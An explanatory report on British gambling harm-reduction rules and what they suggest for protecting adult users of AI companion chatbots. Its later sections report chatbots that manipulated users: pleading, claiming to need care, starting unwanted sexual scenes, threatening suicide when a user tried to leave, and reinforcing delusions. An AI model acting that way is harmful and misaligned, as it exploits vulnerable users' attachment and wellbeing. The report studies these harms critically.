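GAMSTOP is Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling. A person registers once with identifying details and chooses to be excluded for six months, one year or five years. Every licensed online gambling company has to check its customers against the list and refuse anyone on it. Without a shared list, someone excluded from one casino could open an account with another in minutes.

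Webb reports in *Gambling sector's unlicensed market claims don't match evidence* that nearly 700,000 people have signed up for the national self-exclusion scheme. This shows demand for such a scheme, but not how many of them stopped gambling. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed online gamblers in Sweden, which has a similar scheme. Of those who had excluded themselves, 38% said they had gambled anyway. The survey relied on self-reports and covered only current online gamblers, so it probably missed many people for whom exclusion had worked.

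Randomized trials of self-exclusion are rare because researchers can't ethically deny it to someone who wants it. In *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites*, Caillon and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 60 French gamblers to a seven-day exclusion or no exclusion. They found no short-term benefit, although after two months the excluded group reported less desire to gamble. A week is much shorter than any exclusion GAMSTOP offers, and the participants hadn't sought exclusion, so the result is weak evidence about people who sign up for five years.

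The scheme protects people who have tried to stop gambling only on sites that check its list. Two British inquests from 2026, which Webb describes, show this limit most clearly. Coroners concluded that gambling disorder had contributed to the suicides of two people who had registered with GAMSTOP but ended up on illegal sites. Such sites advertise themselves as "not on GamStop", which helps people who have excluded themselves find them. The Gambling Commission says that much of the illegal operators' activity targets this group.

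### Limits that gamblers set for themselves

Many gambling sites let customers limit how much they deposit in a day, week or month. But few people use optional tools like this, and those who do can choose a limit so high that it never affects them.

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) describes a trial in which 4,328 online slots players were randomly assigned either to receive a prompt to set a deposit limit or to use the site as usual. Over the next 90 days, 45% of the prompted players set a limit, compared with 6.5% of the others, but the two groups lost about the same amount of money.

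This is discouraging for Britain, which since October 2025 has required gambling companies to prompt new customers to set a limit before their first deposit. A regulator that judged the rule by how many people set limits would consider it a success even if nobody gambled less.

Pop-up messages do little better. In *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up* (2015), Auer and Griffiths studied a site that displayed a message after 1,000 consecutive spins. With a plain message, 0.67% of players who saw it stopped at once. After the site added information about how other people played and about common mistaken beliefs, the share roughly doubled to 1.39%, but more than 98% still kept playing. The researchers compared periods before and after the change instead of assigning players at random, so other changes may account for some of the difference.

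### Norway's compulsory loss limit

Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, has capped each customer's total losses at 20,000 kroner a month (roughly $2,000) since 2016. Customers may choose a lower limit but not a higher one. Because the company knows who its customers are and holds a legal monopoly on most online gambling, one cap can cover nearly all the lawful games a person might play.

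*The Effect of Loss-Limit Reminders on Gambling Behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) uses records from Norsk Tipping, which sent customers a message when they had lost 80% of their limit. Customers who received the message gambled less in the following months than other customers did. Their gambling would probably have fallen somewhat even without the message, because people tend to reach 80% of a limit in an unusually heavy month and then return to normal.

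In University of Bergen surveys, 1.4% of Norwegians had a gambling problem in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. Strict limits may have helped, but no one can credit the loss limit alone, because Norway also acted against foreign gambling sites in these years and the pandemic changed how people spent their time. The limit also doesn't protect a Norwegian who gambles on a foreign site, or a student who can't afford to lose even 5,000 kroner.

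### Lower stakes for young adults

Britain has no overall loss limit, but it does restrict how much a person can bet on one spin of an online slot game. The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* lists a maximum of £5 for all adults from April 9, 2025, and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May 21. Slot machines in physical premises already had legal limits, while online stakes were in theory unlimited, according to the *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* from DCMS, the government department responsible for gambling. DCMS had consulted on limits of between £2 and £15.

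The aim was to reduce "the intensity of losses" among people at risk, according to RPC's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), an opinion from the government's Regulatory Policy Committee. The effect on the fastest possible play is easy to calculate. British slot games must leave at least 2.5 seconds between spins, which allows 1,440 spins an hour. If a game pays back 95% of stakes on average:

- at £5 a spin, a player stakes £7,200 an hour and can expect to lose £360;
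- at £2 a spin, a player stakes £2,880 an hour and can expect to lose £144.

These limits slow heavy losses but don't stop them. A 22-year-old who plays for three hours at the maximum stake can still expect to lose over £400.

The industry as a whole hasn't shrunk. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino companies' yield (the money they keep after paying winnings) rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26. AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026* summarizes the regulator's figures for January to March 2026. Compared with the last quarter before the limits began, slots yield rose 12% and active slots accounts rose 6%, so the average account lost about 6% more. Sessions of over an hour fell 12%, even though total sessions rose 18%.

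These figures can't show whether the limits worked. Total losses can rise if many casual players each lose a little more, even when the few people who used to bet £50 a spin lose far less. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026), an earlier release in the same series, also states that the data don't cover every company and may include free bets. A better test would compare 24-year-olds with 25-year-olds, who are alike in most ways but have different limits. NatCen, a research institute, is evaluating the stake limits along with several other reforms, and the Gambling Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

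### Watching for harm

Companies must also monitor how adults gamble. Rhodes lists the signs they must consider, including spending patterns, time spent gambling, use of tools such as deposit limits, and frequent changes of payment method. A company that sees these signs might stop sending someone promotions, help them set a limit or close the account.

A gambling company has a reason to ignore harm, because the customers who spend the most may be the ones in trouble. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) estimates that between 1.0 and 1.5 million British adults have a gambling problem, and finds that the industry is "particularly reliant" on a small group of high spenders. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) reports that high spenders are two to four times as likely as other people to have a formal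 debt repayment plan.

In July 2026 the Commission decided to introduce a check aimed at this group. When a customer's net deposits (the money paid in minus the money withdrawn) pass a threshold, the company asks a credit reference agency whether they are in financial difficulty. The agency reports defaults, serious arrears and debt plans. The customer doesn't have to send documents, and the check doesn't affect their credit score.

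| Stage | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Suppose a 23-year-old and a 40-year-old each deposit £300 a week and withdraw nothing. Under the final rules, the younger would face a check in the seventh week and the older in the eleventh. In the first stage, neither would face a check.

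The pilot showed that the check is practical. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need one, and the agencies could assess 97% of those without asking for documents, so fewer than one account in 1,000 would need another method. But these figures don't show that anyone gambled less because of the check. During the early stages, the Commission won't punish a company that learns of a customer's debts and does nothing.

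Rhodes concedes that the check misses harm at lower levels of spending. The Commission accepts this because credit data are sensitive, and it considers access justified only when a customer spends large sums. Most customers therefore reveal nothing, whereas an age check requires everyone to provide proof.

### Do strict rules push people to illegal sites?

The industry's main objection to all these measures is that heavy gamblers will move to unlicensed sites, which have no limits and ignore GAMSTOP. If enough do, the rules could leave the people most at risk worse off. The dispute is partly about the size of the illegal market, and estimates vary widely.

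The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019* covers the highest of these figures, which came from H2 Gambling Capital, a firm that sells data on the industry. The Betting and Gaming Council, the licensed industry's trade body, gave a lower figure in a sponsored PoliticsHome article, *The illegal gambling market*, and had earlier publicized a much lower one, also through PoliticsHome. The regulator has tracked visits to illegal sites, and SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026) reports the results.

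| Who produced or publicized it | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H2 Gambling Capital | Bets with offshore companies | £16.6 billion in 2025, up from about £5 billion in 2019 |
| Betting and Gaming Council, 2026 | Stakes on unlicensed sites | About £10 billion a year |
| Betting and Gaming Council, earlier study | Illegal stakes, online and in person | Up to £4.3 billion a year, of which £2.7 billion online |
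| Gambling Commission | Time spent on illegal sites | No sustained growth over 21 months |

The largest numbers are for stakes, which are much bigger than losses because gamblers bet the same money many times. Someone who starts with £100 on a game that keeps 5% of each stake will bet about £2,000 before the money runs out. At that rate, £10 billion in stakes would produce about £500 million in losses, less than a tenth of what licensed online casinos keep. Even by H2's estimate, licensed companies take 92% of betting, down from 97% in 2019.

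The trade body has an interest in a large figure, since it uses the illegal market to argue against higher taxes and tighter rules. Two groups of reform-minded members of Parliament called industry-commissioned estimates "highly uncertain" in a report covered by SBC News' *UK betting advertising under pressure again* (2026). The regulator has its own interest in showing that its rules haven't backfired, and its method, which relies on British traffic data, may miss gamblers who use VPNs. VPN use jumped after Britain's pornography age checks began. The Commission has urged caution about any precise figure published without a margin of error.

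None of these estimates shows how many people left licensed sites because of a particular rule. Payment records come closer. *UKGC Study* (2026) used bank data and found that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed ones, so most were adding to their lawful gambling rather than replacing it. But 45% of them scored at least 8 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire on which that score indicates a gambling problem. The industry is therefore right that many people who use illegal sites have gambling problems, even if it exaggerates how many people the rules have driven there.

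Some rules may push more customers to illegal sites than others. Companies told the Commission that demands for bank statements have this effect, and Rhodes argues that the new financial check will reduce the risk by replacing most of those demands. This is plausible, but the check may still drive away people it stops from gambling with borrowed money.

### What makes the rules enforceable

The Commission can do all this because nobody may lawfully offer online gambling to people in Britain without a license. It can attach conditions to the license, and fine a company that breaks them or withdraw its license. It has to rely on other businesses to act against unlicensed sites. *UKGC postpones launch of Financial Risk Assessment program* reports 741 cease-and-desist letters to operators and advertisers, more than 266,000 web addresses removed from search engines and 1,134 sites taken down or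 blocked in Britain. The government's Illegal Gambling Taskforce also works to cut off payments to unlicensed sites.

A chatbot regulator has much less power and information than a gambling regulator. The American laws on companion chatbots don't require a license, so a state usually has to sue after something has gone wrong. There are payment records for subscriptions, but not for free services or models run on home computers.

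Payments are also a weaker measure of harm for companion apps than for gambling. Gambling operators record exactly how much each customer loses, and a loss of £3,000 is bad for nearly anyone who can't afford it. A companion app may charge the same monthly fee to someone who chats for ten minutes a week and someone who has stopped seeing friends. The company could count hours or messages instead, but a novelist working on a long scene and a lonely man who can't log off may have identical totals. The closest thing to a common statistic will be California's count of crisis referrals, which could be high either because many users are in danger or because the company is good at noticing them.

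These laws also don't create an industry-wide exclusion list. Such a list would conflict with the most private age checks. GAMSTOP works because each gambling company knows its customers' names and birth dates, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide from a chatbot company. The chatbot company could turn away people who had asked to be barred only if it knew who its users were, or if a trusted third party confirmed that each user wasn't on the list.

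## What risks remain when every user is a verified adult?

Even if a roleplay service kept out all minors and borrowed accounts, some of its adult users would probably still become dependent on their companions, and a few might come to serious harm. In trials lasting three or four weeks, chatbots have had little average effect on adults' well-being. But chatbots designed to seek a relationship made people more attached without making them healthier. No trial or long-term study appears to isolate the effects of erotic or uncensored roleplay, the content that age gates are meant to control.

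### Dependence and loneliness

Chatbots can comfort people, at least for a while. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of longer chatbot use. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after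 the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. For the same amount of use, people who typed were also more dependent than people who talked.

But the researchers didn't control how long people chatted, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion app, so the results are weak evidence about people who roleplay with a chatbot for three hours a night.

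A larger British trial directly tested the effects of a chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal (relationship-seeking) or colder and more formal (relationship-avoiding). They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to different settings for four weeks of short weekday conversations. The table compares the two kinds of settings, with the first four rows on scales from 0 to 100.

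| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 points |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect |
| Social health | No detectable effect |

The warmer chatbots became less appealing over time, while attachment grew. They scored 11 points higher for engagement in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics.

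This pattern is an early warning sign, not a diagnosis of addiction, and the study compared the chatbot with a deliberately cold one rather than with no chatbot. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment.

Other research is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on another review, whose 12 studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

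Year-long studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, but not on a broader and more stable one.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being, largely because they spent less time with people in person. The effects were small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first.

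### The gap in research on erotic roleplay

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68% of the 4,664 sessions, and roleplay about illicit or taboo subjects in 31%. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, while people who used them more intensively for any purpose reported higher well-being. The main analysis compared companionship with other uses, but it did not compare sexual roleplay with other roleplay.

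Dolan (2025) reports that an American survey linked frequent use of romantic and sexual AI to depression and lower life satisfaction. But the survey measured romantic and sexual chats together, according to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed, and depressed people may be more likely to seek out such chats.

Pearson and Curtis wrote in January 2025 that AI sexting was "yet to be formally studied" (*Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*). Confident claims that it is harmless or dangerous still rest on research on other subjects. To test such claims, a trial could give adults who already use these services the same companion, with explicit scenes turned on for half of them and off for the rest.

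*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who reported feeling hooked on sexual chats because they could get exactly the scene they wanted at any moment. It treats this as potentially compulsive but not as a separate type of addiction. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with companions were mainly about sex, while companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. People may avoid posting about sexual use, but these posts suggest that removing explicit scenes would leave much of the attachment in place.

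### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

The most serious known cases involve adults who lost touch with reality. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the danger arises when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and the chatbot flatters them or makes things up. For example, a user might suggest that strangers are sending him signals. The chatbot agrees and adds details, which he takes as confirmation, and his next message goes further.

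Roleplay could make this worse because a good roleplay partner accepts whatever the other person invents. If a user asks a chatbot to play a prophet, "You have been chosen" suits the role, but the chatbot may not detect when the user has stopped pretending.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. He was old enough to pass any age check, but a chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

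*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chatbot conversations of people harmed by delusional spirals, including one who died by suicide. The chatbots encouraged grandiose ideas, used affectionate language, and responded poorly to suicidal and violent thoughts. Conversations with relationship themes tended to be extremely long. Because the researchers selected cases in which people had been harmed, the study can't show how common the problem is or whether these people would have become ill anyway.

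An adults-only service should still expect users in crisis. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help.

### Commercial pressure and real people

A company that charges a subscription earns more if its users can't bring themselves to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and began unwanted sexual scenes. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it shows that verified adults can encounter tactics most people would consider abusive in a human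 partner.

A model may learn to plead without anyone at the company writing such lines, if the company trains it on users' immediate ratings or on how long they stay. Consumer law can sometimes apply to this kind of pressure. Chen and Hiniker note that the dating company Match Group came under a permanent US order after it tried to get people to subscribe by sending them teasers saying that someone liked them.

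Like fake images, sexual roleplay can harm people who never use the service. A man can ask a companion to play a colleague in a sexual scene, using her name and details of her life. If the text stays private, it resembles an ordinary fantasy, but it becomes more dangerous if he sends it to her, shows it to others or starts to believe that she shares his feelings. A filter can recognize a celebrity's name, but "Anna from accounts" looks like an invented character. The company could refuse such scenes when a user says the person is real, and give victims a way to report misuse.

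### Why age is a weak proxy for vulnerability

Even a perfect age check would admit a user who turned 18 last week, has stopped seeing friends and talks to her AI companion until dawn because she doesn't want to be alive. The same check would refuse a contented 17-year-old who writes fantasy romance with a chatbot for half an hour on Sundays.

Being older doesn't clearly protect adult users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and those who had already used companion apps became more dependent. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same system can intensify the emotional state a user already has, for better or worse.

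An age limit still has advantages, because age is objective and fairly easy to prove, and the rule applies to everyone equally. Screening people for depression before they could read erotica would be far more intrusive, and people could lie to get in. The weakness of age as a proxy is therefore a reason to supplement the age limit, rather than replace it, with protections that respond to how a chatbot and its user behave.

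### Freedom and manufactured demand

The liberal case against further limits is that competent adults should be free to choose intense fiction, even if others find it disturbing or a waste of time. Publishers don't have to show that a horror novel improves readers' health before selling it. Some people also use roleplay to cope. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes a Character.AI user who replays situations that once triggered mental health episodes because the chatbot offers "a safe environment that is controlled". For someone who is housebound or grieving, the realistic alternative to a companion chatbot may be having no one to talk to. Given the small average effects in trials, restricting everyone to protect a minority would deprive many people at little risk of something they enjoy.

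The public-health argument is that a product's design helps create demand for it. In the British trial, people randomly assigned a warm chatbot later wanted more AI companionship than the others did. An adult who consents at the age check can't fully anticipate how the product will change what she wants. Companies also tend to train models on people's immediate preferences, although the appeal of warmth fades with use. Even a small effect can matter across millions of users. If one in 1,000 of 10 million adults developed a serious problem, that would be 10,000 people.

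The main disagreement is over how far a user's wishes remain her own once the product has begun to shape them. The British trial gives the public-health side only modest support because it measured what people said they wanted rather than what they did afterwards. It also tested the chatbot's manner, not explicit content, so it supports limiting techniques that deepen attachment more than it supports banning sex scenes.

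A chatbot that plays a jealous lover is a harder case, because some adults will want one. A service could let them choose this character at the start and change it at any time. This would respect their choice better than an affection score that makes every companion more possessive over the weeks.

### Limits and breaks

A user might decide in advance to spend no more than an hour a night with her companion, or $20 a month on virtual gifts. The app would then enforce the limit at 1 a.m., when she is lonely and tempted to continue. To make the limit effective, the company could let her lower it immediately but make her wait a day to raise it.

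Evidence suggests that time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of harm. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between companion users' session length and their loneliness. The two were linked through problematic use, such as compulsive chatting. A time limit might therefore miss a distressed user who chats for 20 minutes. A spending limit has a clearer purpose because it caps how much money a user can lose. Neither limit reduces privacy much, since the company already records time and payments, and users keep their freedom if they set the limits themselves. But gamblers who set their own limits lost about as much as others, so companies shouldn't expect too much from optional tools.

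Longer breaks have some experimental support. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended. The break didn't detectably change mood or general well-being. Participants used AI mainly for productivity and had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so people attached to a companion chatbot might react differently. A pop-up suggesting a short rest is also a much weaker measure than two weeks without AI.

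A sudden break can itself cause distress, as Replika's changes did. In the British trial, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A companion app could reduce this distress by letting users choose how long the break lasts and keeping the character unchanged until they return.

### Self-exclusion across services

A national list like the one for British gamblers could bar someone from every companion app at once. But it would record the names of people who had struggled with erotic chatbots, and a leak could humiliate them.

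The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests a more private method. Their software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for people who had agreed to stop using them. A similar blocker for companion apps could run on a user's own devices, so no chatbot company would need to learn who she was. She could give a friend the password or set a one-week delay on cancelling the block.

The blocker would be less reliable than a national list because she could borrow another phone, and the blocker's makers would have to keep adding new services. It could also record which sites she tried to open, so that record should stay on the device. Because she asked for the restriction, it respects her freedom as long as it ends on the date she chose.

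### Breaking character in a crisis

If a chatbot playing a pirate captain gives a crisis line's number, the user may think it's part of the story. The service could use software to watch for signs of suicidal intent, pause the scene and ask in plain language whether the user is in danger. If she is, the chatbot would stay out of character and help her reach a person. Chatbots responded poorly in the chat logs of people harmed by delusional spirals, which shows why a company can't rely on the character to handle this.

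False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting users in crisis, because fiction often depicts despair. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and detection software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly interrupt 90 and wrongly interrupt 999. The first interruption should therefore be brief, and a user who is writing a tragedy should be able to return to it.

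Using software to analyze intimate conversations and interrupt a scene intrudes on privacy more than a time limit does. A company can reduce the intrusion by using the result only to interrupt the scene, without adding it to a profile or automatically telling the police. Adults lose little autonomy if the interruption offers help and doesn't close the account.

### Letting people leave

A companion chatbot could say a simple goodbye when a user wants to leave. It would not beg, threaten self-harm, claim that it would suffer if left alone, or send messages afterwards to make the user feel guilty. This would address the behavior that Chen and Hiniker documented, and a company could apply it to every user without knowing their age or health.

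Companies can test for such behavior before release. *CoMPASS* simulates users who become isolated and almost totally dependent on a chatbot, then measures how much the chatbot reinforces that dependence. The British trial also shows that a chatbot's warmth can be adjusted, and that people came to find the cooler versions more engaging over the month.

Users lose almost no privacy if the company uses simulated conversations. The rule does limit fiction somewhat, since a user may want a scene in which a lover begs her to stay. It can allow that scene during roleplay and apply only when she tries to close the app, delete the character or cancel her subscription.

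### Stricter defaults from 18 to 24

For young adults, chatbots could by default remember less, show no unprompted affection and include regular breaks, with users free to change these settings. Many people never change a default, so this could slow attachment without forbidding anything. According to research cited by Chen and Hiniker, young adults are the heaviest users of AI companions, at an age when many are exploring romance for the first time.

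That is evidence that younger adults are more exposed, but it doesn't show that the same use harms them more. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, older adults were slightly more dependent, which suggests the opposite. British gambling rules set lower maximum stakes for under-25s, but the harm from a large bet is more obvious than the harm from a long conversation.

The rule would also weaken the most private age checks, because the service would need a second proof that a user is over 24. A 22-year-old might reasonably resent having different settings from a 26-year-old. Giving every adult the gentler defaults would avoid both problems and also reach a 40-year-old, whom an age-based default would miss.
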